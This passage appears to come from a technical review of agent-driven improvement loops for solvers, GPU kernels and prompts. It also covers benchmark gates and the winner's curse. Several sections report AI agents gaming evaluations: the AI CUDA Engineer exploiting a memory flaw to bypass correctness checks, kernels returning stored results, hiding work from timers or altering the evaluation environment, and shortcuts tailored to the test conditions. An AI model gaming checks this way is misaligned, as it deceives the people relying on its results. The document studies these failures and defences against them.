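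With three subsystems, a loop can test all eight combinations of old and new parts. Yu and Ren may have done this in every cycle, since they call their eight synthesis procedures a "full ablation suite", but they describe the procedures only as variations in optimisation, mapping, buffering and gate sizing. Ten subsystems would have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a benchmark that takes hours.

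The differences in the table are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error ranges. Averaging can also create an apparent interaction. If one change halves the score of one circuit and another halves the score of a second, each change alone gives an average of 0.75 across the two. The product of these averages is about 0.56, but the two changes together average 0.50, even though neither affects the other. The ablation is therefore better evidence that separate gains don't simply multiply than that any particular pair of subsystems works well together.

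Yu and Ren report results on the same circuits they used for selection. These circuits came from standard academic collections, including ISCAS, ITC'99 and EPFL, and the agents received feedback on them in every cycle. The paper doesn't name any held-out circuits, so the 8.3 per cent overall gain may partly reflect tuning to these collections.

### Isolating challengers with Git

Separate directories stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but all three ABC agents contributed to one shared program. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, which isolates each task completely. HORIZON edits hardware designs and their tests, not the software that engineers use to make them.

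HORIZON uses Git worktrees, which are separate working folders linked to the same repository, each with its own version of the files. An agent can change or break the code in one worktree without affecting the files in another. If the attempt fails, the system can discard it and return to the last accepted version.

In HORIZON, a person writes a plain-text description of the task, and an agent turns it into a "project pack" with instructions, an automatic evaluator and a rule for accepting changes. Another agent then edits the design and runs the evaluator. If the result meets the rule, HORIZON saves the edited design as a commit, a permanent checkpoint in Git's history, and attaches the test results as a note. Otherwise, it logs the rejected change and the reason. Later attempts can use both records, and a researcher can replay the search.

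With GPT-5.3 as the agent, HORIZON passed 47.8 per cent of tasks after the first iteration and eventually reached 100 per cent on every benchmark suite, counting one task whose specification conflicted with its test. The hardest category, completing partly written hardware code, started at 3.2 per cent and took 82 iterations. That category used 56 million of the project's 210 million tokens. About 91 per cent of all tokens were cached input, which is cheaper.

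These results measure repair more than competition between versions. The loop stops working on a design once it passes, so it doesn't look for a faster or smaller one. The agent also saw the output of the tests that determined the final score. Yu, Deng and colleagues warn that the agent may have fitted designs to those tests instead of the full specification.

The same isolation would let a champion/challenger loop try several edits in parallel. But if two challengers each beat the champion, merging them creates a third program that nobody has tested. The two edits may be optimisations that do the same job, which Git can't detect if they change different lines. The loop therefore has to put the merged version through the gates and the benchmark.

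### A champion for each kind of input

Specialisation avoids some of this difficulty, because a change for one kind of input doesn't have to help with any other. Green and colleagues, for example, specialise SAT solvers to single families of formulas, which they call "automated hyperspecialization". Their 189 families group 31,809 formulas by origin, such as a particular puzzle or verification tool.

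Three agents worked independently on each family, using different proof formats. The researchers used scores on the training formulas to choose both the best of the resulting solvers and the competition winner to compare it with. None of the four competition winners was the best choice for more than 32 per cent of families, so specialised solvers could still improve on even strong general champions.

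Many of the agents' solvers recover the original problem behind a formula. For example, one detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold, whereas a general solver might search through a huge number of placements. About 61 per cent of the specialists built solutions or proofs directly from such structure. Only 16 per cent relied on conflict-driven clause learning alone.

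With proof checking included, the specialists beat the chosen general solver on the withheld formulas in 121 of 189 families. They improved PAR-2 fivefold on average, but the gains varied widely, and the specialists were at least 100 times better in 14 per cent of families. Without proof checking, the average improvement was twelvefold.

The tests allowed 600 seconds per formula, while the SAT Competition allows 5,000. A general solver designed for the longer limit may start with strategies that take longer to help, so the average advantage could differ at that limit.

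Building a specialist solver is worthwhile only if it has enough formulas to solve. An agent's first submission took 28 minutes on average, cost $10.63 and was 1.7 times better than the general solver. When Green and colleagues simulated different workloads and machine sizes, existing solvers were usually the best choice for small jobs, but some form of specialisation was best in most families once there were more than 2,000 formulas.

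### Specialising through options

An agent can also specialise a program by changing its options instead of its source code. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to tune cvc5, an open-source solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT extends SAT with objects such as integers, arrays and floating-point numbers. The solver has 494 options that control, for example, how it simplifies a formula and which search strategies it runs. The agents changed 78 of them.

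The aim was to find as many valid solutions as possible within 24 seconds per problem. The SMT competition groups its problems into divisions, and Wang and colleagues kept a separate champion configuration for each of 13 divisions. Over nine weeks, agents made 4,545 proposals using the documentation, source code and records of earlier experiments. A proposal could change several divisions at once, but the system judged each one separately:

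```
for each division changed by the proposal:
    if any answer is wrong or unverified: restore old options
    else if old result was invalid or new count > old count: keep
    else: restore old options
```

In one round, an agent edited five divisions. The system kept the changes in the two that improved and restored the old options in the other three. This is safer than rolling back ABC's subsystems separately, because a division's options affect only the problems in that division. ABC's three subsystems all process the same circuit, so removing one change can affect how much the others help.

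Wang and colleagues then tested the configurations on competition problems they had not used for tuning. The geometric mean of validated solutions per division rose by 7.8 per cent on the 2026 problems and 6.8 per cent on the 2025 problems. Ten of the 13 divisions improved in 2026 and eight in 2025. In 2026, nonlinear integer arithmetic gained the most solutions, rising from 481 to 640, but nonlinear real arithmetic fell from 556 to 504. The total number of validated solutions across all divisions rose less, by 3.3 per cent in 2026 and 2.3 per cent in 2025.

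The comparison partly measures adaptation to the time limit. The official cvc5 results came from runs that allowed 1,200 seconds, and the researchers counted only the answers given within 24 seconds. The official schedule could spend 420 seconds on its first strategy, so the others might not start within 24 seconds. In a test on 20 integer problems that the tuned solver had solved, the reference version solved one. Giving it the 24-second limit raised this to eight, and running five strategies in parallel raised it to 12. The official and tuned runs also used different machines.

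A division can still be too broad for one champion. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, the tuned configuration solved more problems in the ITS family (420, up from 189) but fewer in the SAT14 family (19, down from 146). In training, switching off one reasoning method recovered more than 80 SAT14 solutions but lost 88 to 99 ITS solutions, so the system kept the method on. SAT14 made up about 2 per cent of the division's training problems but 17 per cent of its test problems. If the training set had matched the test set's proportions, the system might have switched the method off.

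Separate champions for the two families could have avoided this tradeoff, but the rules prohibited choosing options by family. Scores would also have been noisier, because each group would have had fewer problems. Noise was already a concern because 31 of the 57 changes accepted in the last phase of tuning had won by a single problem. Each additional champion also means more comparisons, and so more chances for a false promotion.

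### The case for one general champion

A general program is easier to maintain than a set of specialists. The three agents per family produced 567 final SAT solvers, totaling nearly 500,000 lines of code. A company that deployed even one solver per family would have 189 programs to build, test and update. An improvement to a general solver can benefit many users, but each specialist may need its own version. Agents could do much of this work, but the company would still need tests and representative problems for every family.

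General programs also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all the specialists check whether a formula has the structure they expect, and most decline formulas from other families, which prevents many wrong answers but leaves those formulas unsolved. In Green and colleagues' worst case, a graph-colouring family, the withheld set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses. The agent had seen no similar example, and its specialist solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the general one. Without that formula, the specialist would have been twice as good as the general one, with checking included.

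Tests inside real applications showed the same weakness. In circuit checking for OpenTitan, an open-source hardware project, the existing tool handled all 16 new circuit pairs, but a specialist supported only eight. On those eight, the specialist was about twice as fast, including proof checking. In the software verifier CBMC, the native solver completed all 15 new tasks. The specialist completed 14 without proof checking and 13 with it, and it was slower on the tasks that both completed. The native solver can also reuse work between related queries, but the specialist could not.

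Overfitting is harder to detect in a narrow family. Green and colleagues found little of it on average, but their smallest families had only a few formulas. One integer-programming family had six, of which two were for testing. Success on two formulas is weak evidence of success on the next one from the same source. A broad benchmark gives more evidence about general performance, although it can hide a serious loss on one type of problem.

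A specialist also has to beat a strong general program, not just the one it started from. In AutoSAT, another system that Sun helped develop, language models rewrote parts of a SAT solver for particular datasets. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat, a simpler solver, on 12 of 19 datasets, but beat Kissat, a strong general solver, on only four. A general solver can also do well on different kinds of formulas. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat won the main track's rankings for satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas and both together.

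A system can combine the two approaches by sending familiar inputs to a specialist and everything else to the general champion, including inputs that the specialist rejects. Some specialised database systems already fall back on a general engine in this way. The general champion is still needed, but a specialist has to beat it only on the inputs the specialist will receive. A fair benchmark of the combined system would include the time spent recognising each input and any time lost before the fallback starts.

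## What the gate and the benchmark can certify

Whether a loop keeps one champion or many, it promotes new versions based on a gate and a score. Calling a new version better combines three claims: the code is correct, it scores better on the benchmark, and it does its intended job better. Correctness and speed don't guarantee each other, and a program that has both in a test can still crash or make no difference in the product that uses it.

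GPU kernels show how much these claims can differ. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. AI models consist largely of such computations, so faster kernels can make a model cheaper to train and run. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 kernel-writing problems, each with a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A generated kernel must match the reference's output to within a small rounding error. Its score is the speedup, PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

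### What each gate establishes

The gates below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and each of them lets some faulty code through.

| Gate | What a pass establishes | A faulty challenger that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code obeys the rules of the language | A kernel that fills its output with zeros |
| Finite tests | The outputs are right for a fixed list of inputs | A program that handles only the listed inputs |
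| Comparison with a reference program | The outputs match the reference on every input tried | A kernel that fails on negative numbers, if every trial input is positive |
| Checked certificate for each answer | Each accepted answer is right | A solver that never finishes on formulas unlike those in the benchmark |
| Formal equivalence | The outputs match the reference on all permitted inputs, in a mathematical model of the machine | A kernel that overflows on real hardware, if the model uses exact numbers |

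A reference program is more useful than a fixed list of tests because it gives the expected output for any input, so the loop can keep generating new tests. The inputs still have to vary in the right ways. KernelBench's standard check draws numbers between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The kernel returned its input, which is correct when nothing is negative, and measured 374 times faster than PyTorch. Testing with negative numbers exposed this shortcut. Testing other input sizes would not have, because the kernel took the shortcut only at the size used in the test.

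The reference can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench problems whose reference outputs zero for every input. A kernel that only writes zeros would match such a reference perfectly, and it would even pass formal verification, which proves only that the two programs agree.

Some errors depend on timing instead of the input. A GPU runs many threads at once, and a barrier makes them wait for one another. Without a barrier, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading, which is called a data race. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) gives an example of a kernel of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier. On a particular GPU, the threads may always finish in a harmless order, so the kernel can pass every test and then fail on different hardware.

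Certificates make it possible to check each answer without trusting the code that produced it. SATLUTION checked its solvers' proofs this way, and the ABC loop checked its synthesized circuits. Users can keep checking answers after deployment, so they can catch wrong results caused by bugs that the benchmark missed. But a GPU kernel normally returns only numbers, with nothing to show that they are right, so a stronger guarantee than testing usually requires a proof about the kernel's code.

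Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, introduced the first tool for such proofs, Volta. It is sound, meaning that it accepts only equivalent kernels, and for a defined class of kernels it is also complete, meaning that it can confirm every equivalent pair. LARK uses agents to write the proofs and Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify them. For a kernel K and a PyTorch specification S, it proves a statement of this form:

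For every permitted input x, and every starting state of memory that holds x: K finishes without a fault, and output(K) = S(x)

LARK also has to prove that the kernel has no data races. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five of the harder kernels in one benchmark. It also verified nine of ten kernels sampled from software that companies use to run language models, and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

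The proof is about a simplified machine, however. LARK's model has unlimited memory, so a kernel can write beyond the space reserved for its output without violating the theorem. On a real GPU, the same write might corrupt other data. The model also uses exact numbers, whereas a GPU rounds them and has a largest number it can represent. Consider two formulas for the same function:

eˣ / (1 + eˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

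The formulas eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) are equal for all real numbers x, but they can give different results in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 100, eˣ is too large to represent and becomes infinity, so the first formula becomes infinity divided by infinity, which has no valid value, while the second correctly gives 1. A proof over real numbers would let a challenger replace the second formula with the first.

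Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) address this in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* by reasoning directly about 32-bit numbers. They found faulty kernels that passed both ordinary tests and proof methods based on real numbers or integers. Their proofs treat eˣ as an unknown function and assume that the PyTorch reference and the kernel compute it the same way, which may be false if the reference runs on a CPU and the kernel on a GPU. The proofs also assume there are no data races, which a separate tool checks under conditions the agent itself writes.

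A loop therefore still needs to run a kernel after proving it correct. A test on real hardware can reveal an overflow that LARK's model excludes, and LARK's developers leave rounding errors to such tests. None of these gates shows that the kernel is fast.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and then evolved the CUDA code to run faster. Sakana AI said in its technical report that the system had optimised 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and speedups of at least 50 times for some operations. The headline claim was a speedup of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

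Outside analysts could not reproduce the speedups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article updated on 24 February, quotes the company's admission that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

The system cheated without being instructed to. Computation takes time, so a kernel that skips it will beat every kernel that does the full computation, provided the gate fails to detect the omission. A loop that keeps the fastest version then promotes the faulty kernel and builds on it. Running more cycles makes this more likely, because each challenger is another chance to hit a flaw in the evaluation.

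Sakana AI later replaced the original announcement with the abstract of a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The paper gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark with more varied test conditions.

### False speedups in 2026

Stricter checks still removed much of the apparent progress. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in *KernelBench-Verified*. They added three altered versions of each input: three times larger, a hundred times smaller, and with the signs reversed. They also made the PyTorch baseline fairer by switching on TF32, which runs matrix multiplications on the GPU's fastest units at slightly reduced precision. GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard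 protocol, but only 0.88 times as fast after both changes.

Most of the drop came from the fairer opponent. On problems that combine several operations, TF32 alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests then reduced it only to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single operations, where they reduced the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before TF32 reduced it to 0.90. A correctness gate can't detect a weak opponent, because the kernels that beat it may be correct. A loop that starts from a badly configured champion can report large gains that disappear under ordinary settings.

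These results don't show that the models can't write fast kernels. In BF16, a lower-precision format for which PyTorch uses the fast units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on the combined operations. The models also answered in a single turn, without compiling or profiling their code, although each had five attempts.

The extra tests missed some false speedups too. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual check confirmed four shortcuts that depended on the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could make the problem worse, because an agent that learns which hidden tests it failed can adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying error.

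When agents can submit repeatedly, exploits become routine in the results. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents optimise 235 problems and flagged 14.5 per cent of the submissions. The exploits ran work that the timer could not measure, reused earlier answers, or altered the evaluation environment. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early runs reported speedups of more than 1,000 times because the kernel returned stored results.

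As defences, Lin and colleagues supply fresh inputs for each timed run, execute each submission in a separate process, and check that the timing functions have not changed. A language model reviews the code, and a person inspects any kernel before it becomes a new baseline. *CANN Bench* (2026) requires that the code being measured is the submitted kernel and that the evaluator keeps control of the measurement. These requirements also matter for submissions that produce the right answer without using a new kernel to compute it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes submissions that called the existing library, or defined a new kernel and never used it.

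Physics provides another check. A kernel cannot finish before the GPU has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so Lin and colleagues estimate a minimum time:

T_min = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

For one of their problems, this estimate is 0.06 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.01 milliseconds would trigger an audit. The cause might be an exploit or an error in the estimate, which is based on the sizes of the inputs but not their values. An exploit that produces a plausible speedup would pass this check.

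The minimum time also shows how much faster a kernel could still get. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the estimated minimum, so a large speedup may just mean that the reference was slow.

Strict evaluation can also reject good code. *SOL-ExecBench* bans CUDA streams, a legitimate way to run GPU work in parallel, because agents used them to hide work from the timer. Ordinary measurement errors can also cause good code to be rejected. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten such errors in 19 experiments. One produced a report that every kernel had cheated when the program had not tested any. Correcting two others revealed three real speedups that the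 errors had hidden.

The researchers found four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel that was known to work through the whole pipeline. Any loop can use this kind of control. It is also worth submitting deliberately broken kernels to confirm that the gate rejects them, as LARK's developers did.

### A faster kernel in a real product

A correct and truly faster kernel may still make little difference. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of a model's running time and becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole model is:

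1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.1 and s = 6.6, the model runs only 1.09 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only 1.11 times as fast.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) compared the speedups that agent-written kernels achieve in isolation with those they achieve in complete models. Five agents spent 6,900 hours rewriting kernels. On isolated kernels, four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x over the kernels that production software already uses. The researchers then installed each agent's winning kernels in 11 complete models, using two sets per agent and model. Only 22 of these 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, average speedups for the models ranged from 0.96x to 1.25x.

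Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the compiler or from input sizes missing from the kernel benchmark. Other kernels passed every individual check but corrupted the model's output. One image generator, for example, produced texture with no recognisable picture.

Kernels that worked separately could also fail when combined. Of 71 winning versions of complete model layers, 26 stopped working correctly when they used the same agent's smaller kernels instead of the production ones. When agents rewrote the layers with those smaller kernels in place, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80. These results support the need to test the merged program in a loop with several subsystems.

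The choice of benchmark changed which agent looked best. On isolated layers, Claude Code reached an average speedup of 4.74, compared with 3.05 for KDA, a planning and review scaffold around the same Claude model. In complete models, KDA scored 1.11 and Claude Code scored 0.35 on a measure that multiplies speedup, correctness and the share of model families that work. Their speedups in complete models were similar, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's worked in six.

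*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) also tests kernels inside the software that will use them and measures how quickly the language model responds. Such tests are too slow to run on every edit if each requires loading a large model. A loop can use the isolated benchmark to discard weak challengers, then require a full-system test before promoting one.

### The evaluator as a ceiling

Better tests may also determine how far a loop can go. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, argue that a fixed evaluator eventually limits self-improvement. In an article about the work, Iacob and colleagues write that an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

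1. The loop chooses between versions using only the evaluator's results.
2. If two versions get the same result, the loop has no basis for choosing the better one.
3. Beyond some level of quality, better versions no longer get better results.
4. Therefore, once the champion reaches that level, the loop cannot reliably select further improvements.

A benchmark with 50 pass/fail tasks has a total score from 0 to 50. Under the keep-if-better rule, each promotion raises the recorded score by at least one, so the loop can make at most 50 promotions, however long it runs.

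The evaluator includes any agent or person whose judgement affects promotion. Such a reviewer can read the code and notice improvements that the benchmark misses, but this doesn't refute the first premise, because the argument then applies to the benchmark and the reviewer together. The two combined may have a much higher ceiling than the benchmark alone.

The third premise is less obvious for running time, which has no perfect score. A kernel can keep getting faster until it approaches the hardware limit. In practice, the gains may become smaller than the measurement noise, so a faster measured time no longer shows that the kernel is faster. An exploit can stop progress sooner, because challengers that do the required work may be unable to beat a champion that skips it.

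A champion can be better than its test shows, because changes that raise the score often help elsewhere. The edits that autoresearch found on a 12-layer model also sped up training of a 24-layer model, although the loop had never tested them there. But the loop had no way to distinguish those edits from others that helped only the smaller model.

In an experiment on writing scientific papers, Iacob and colleagues found that a fixed AI reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so it could no longer identify a better writer. Their coding experiments are weaker evidence of such a ceiling. On one benchmark, the search with a fixed evaluator stopped improving while its best agent still failed a quarter of the held-out tasks. The tests could probably still have distinguished a better agent, so the search must have stalled for some other reason.

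### Evolving the evaluator: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to raise the ceiling by improving the evaluator along with the agents. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. In the coding version, each archive entry contains a coder, a reviewer that accepts or rejects the coder's patches, and a meta-agent that edits both. Executable tests still score the coder, and the reviewer provides a second opinion.

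A moving standard could make scores meaningless, so the system changes reviewers only at fixed checkpoints:

```
while budget remains:
    freeze the current reviewer
    edit and evaluate agents until the next checkpoint
    compare the reviewer with its challengers on labelled examples
    if a challenger wins:
        replace the reviewer
        erase every score that depended on the old one
```

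During an epoch, the period between two checkpoints, the same reviewer scores every coder, so the scores are comparable. Challengers to the reviewer compete on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For code review, these are patches that people accepted or rejected, or that passed or failed tests. The anchor stops the system from promoting a reviewer merely because it gives the current coder high scores.

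A reviewer could still win by luck after judging only a few examples. Iacob and colleagues therefore rank reviewers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. After S correct and F incorrect judgements, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents the plausible values of the true accuracy. A reviewer with 8 correct judgements out of 10 gets about 0.53, and one with 70 out of 100 gets about 0.62. The second reviewer ranks higher despite its lower raw score because there is more evidence of its accuracy.

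This rule protects against small samples but does not require a clear margin. If the current reviewer has 70 correct answers out of 100 and a challenger has 71, the challenger is promoted. The article describes promotion as happening only when a challenger is very likely to be better, but the rule does not guarantee that.

When the system replaces a reviewer, it keeps the results of executable tests but erases the old reviewer's scores, because the new one might have judged the same work differently. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents. When the scores were erased, the new reviewer could change which agents the search favoured, though the strongest lineage usually survived.

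When the reviewer changes, old work may need re-scoring, which takes time. If the reviewer could change after every evaluation, a run of B evaluations might need 1 + 2 + … + B re-scorings, or about B²/2. The system instead allows changes only at checkpoints, after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if it re-scores everything at each checkpoint, the total stays below 2B. For the 12,288 evaluations in the main runs, that means fewer than 25,000 re-scorings instead of about 75 million. In practice, the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it.

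On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the method found its best agents with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than a comparable search with a fixed evaluator. The best agent passed 71.7 per cent of 166 held-out tasks, against 69.9 per cent for the baseline, a difference of three tasks. The token counts cover each search only until it first reached its best agent and exclude the rest of the run. Each method had only one main run, so a lucky edit could have shifted the result.

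On DeepSWE, which has longer software-engineering tasks, the new method passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 per cent) and the baseline passed 21 (75.0 per cent). The new method used more tokens to find its winner, 587 million against 429 million, so the token saving did not carry over to this benchmark.

It is also unclear whether better reviewing caused the improvement on DeepSWE. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, and the winning coder appeared before the last reviewer took over. The gain may have come more from edits that helped both roles, since 83 per cent of the accepted code changes affected parts shared by the coder and the reviewer. With so few tasks, it could also be due to chance.

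The method does not remove the ceiling. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that "the anchor bounds what evaluator evolution can achieve". The original argument also applies to reviewers. If two reviewers do equally well on the labelled examples, the system cannot tell which is better. Errors in the labels can also lead it to promote a worse reviewer.

One proposed way past this limit is to add goals that the anchor does not cover. On DeepSWE and in paper writing, the system collects work that the previous reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting it. This can correct a reviewer that is too lenient, but some of the collected work may deserve acceptance. The final DeepSWE reviewer accepted 21 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, a large improvement, but it also rejected 65 per cent of those that passed.

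## Deciding whether a challenger is better

Even with a sound gate and a fair benchmark, a challenger may score higher than the champion without being a better program. The keep-if-better rule doesn't account for this, because it keeps every challenger that scores higher.

If a champion and a challenger are equally good and their results differ on four of 16 tasks, each of those four is like a coin toss. The challenger comes out ahead if it wins three or four of them, which happens 31 per cent of the time. Twenty cycles with such challengers would produce about six false promotions. If each cycle tries four such challengers, at least one will beat the champion in 78 per cent of cycles, assuming their results are independent.

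### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, because noise that raises a measurement also makes it more likely to come first. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out how large the effect is when a loop keeps whichever version scores better.

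In their model, each cycle produces K challengers from one champion and scores them all on the same n tasks. The measured gain of challenger k over the champion has three parts:

measured gainₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

- Δₖ is the true gain, meaning the difference in accuracy over all tasks of this kind. Across challengers, true gains have mean μ and standard deviation s. If most edits do harm, μ is negative.
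- c is the shared error. All the challengers face the same champion on the same tasks, so if the champion was unlucky on those tasks, every challenger looks better by the same amount.
- ηₖ is the individual error, which is the luck of challenger k alone. It has standard deviation e, and e² is proportional to 1/n.

The model assumes that all three parts are independent and follow normal distributions. Then:

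σ² = s² + e²

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a cycle, excluding the shared error. The reliability, h², is the share of that variation due to real differences between challengers. κ is the average of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.

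On average, the best-scoring challenger's measured gain exceeds the cycle's average by σκ, but only h²σκ of that lead is real, and the other (1 − h²)σκ is overstatement. The shared error does not affect the average overstatement, because it cannot change which challenger comes first and it averages zero on tasks the loop has not used before.

The table shows this calculation for four challengers with s = 0.03 and e² = 0.05/n. Both values are within the range of Hu and Tang's experiments. The last three columns are in percentage points.

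| Tasks (n) | Reliability h² | Measured lead over the average challenger | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 6.53 | 1.46 | 5.07 |
| 256 | 0.82 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 0.61 |

The score overstates the winner's gain by about 5.1 points with 16 tasks, but by only 0.6 points with 256. Winners chosen with 256 tasks are also better, with a real lead almost twice as large.

If the average edit lowers accuracy by 3 points, the winner on 16 tasks will look 3.5 points better than the champion on average but actually be 1.5 points worse. With 256 tasks, it will look 0.4 points better and be 0.2 points worse.

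These figures describe the best-scoring challenger, whether or not the loop promotes it. The overestimate can be larger among promoted challengers alone, because a harmful edit is promoted only when the error in its score is large enough to hide the harm. If a challenger is truly worse than the champion by e, where e is the standard deviation of the error in the challenger's score, the keep-if-better rule promotes it about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, its measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53e.

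A loop could compensate by requiring a larger lead. Hu and Tang show that if there is no shared error and μ and s are known, the rule with the highest expected gain for a single cycle promotes the best challenger only when:

measured gain > −μ · e²/s²

With μ = −0.03 and the other values as before, the threshold is 10.4 points on 16 tasks and 0.65 points on 256. Both equal 1.7 tasks, so the challenger has to lead by at least two tasks. The keep-if-better rule uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average edit neither helps nor harms.

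### Measured and real gains

To test the model, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three jobs: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each cycle, the language model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a selection set that it reused in every cycle. Another 600 tasks for each job formed a held-out set.

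In one group of runs, Hu and Tang also scored every challenger on the held-out tasks. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC at least 75 per cent of first-cycle challengers beat the starting sentence. In later cycles, only 4 to 39 per cent of challengers improved on their champion, depending on the model and the job. On average, later edits lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the edits changed these figures little.

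The size of the winner's curse also matched the model fairly well. When Hu and Tang picked the best of four challengers on 16 tasks, between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead over the others was real.

They then ran a pre-registered study, writing down the hypotheses and design before the first run. It had four combinations of model and job, with eight runs for each selection rule and set size. Under the keep-if-better rule, final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The model never saw the selection tasks, because its example mistakes came from a separate pool, so choosing between versions by their scores was enough to create the gap.

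On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, so anyone reading only the loop's log would have seen steady progress and missed the drop.

A larger selection set led to a better champion on TREC, where going from 16 to 256 tasks increased the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. There was little improvement to select for, since no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points.

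Runs that started from a competent instruction are more like work on a mature codebase, where the easy gains are gone. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 16 selection tasks, the loop measured a gain of 14.8 points on TREC, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. With 256 tasks, it measured a gain of 6.0 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6. These are averages over eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

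Small sets do leave more of the budget for trying edits. Hu and Tang tested this with GEPA, an existing system for improving prompts. After 1,000 evaluations on TREC, GEPA's true gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 tasks. With 16 tasks, it tried about ten times as many prompt rewrites, which may have made up for the poorer selection. But its validation score showed a gain of 38.8 points, about twice the true gain.

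A loop can therefore make real progress with a small selection set, but it needs other tasks to measure that progress. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current champion on 64 tasks that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-cycle run with 16 tasks uses on its challengers. Scoring on the unused tasks removed the average bias in the estimated gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting improvements of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

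Arce's 2026 audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, cited by Hu and Tang, found that the papers commonly omit controls needed for valid results.

### Lock-in

The winner's curse also affects later cycles, because a lucky challenger becomes the champion that others must beat. If a champion has a true accuracy of 60 per cent but scored 70 on the selection set, a challenger with a true accuracy of 65 per cent will probably score about 65 and lose. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

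Lock-in is weaker when the challenger is a small edit of the champion. Such an edit leaves most answers unchanged, including the lucky ones, so much of the luck cancels out when the loop compares the two versions. A complete rewrite doesn't inherit those lucky answers, so it has more trouble matching the champion's inflated score. Reusing a selection set may therefore favour small changes over new designs, although nobody has tested this directly.

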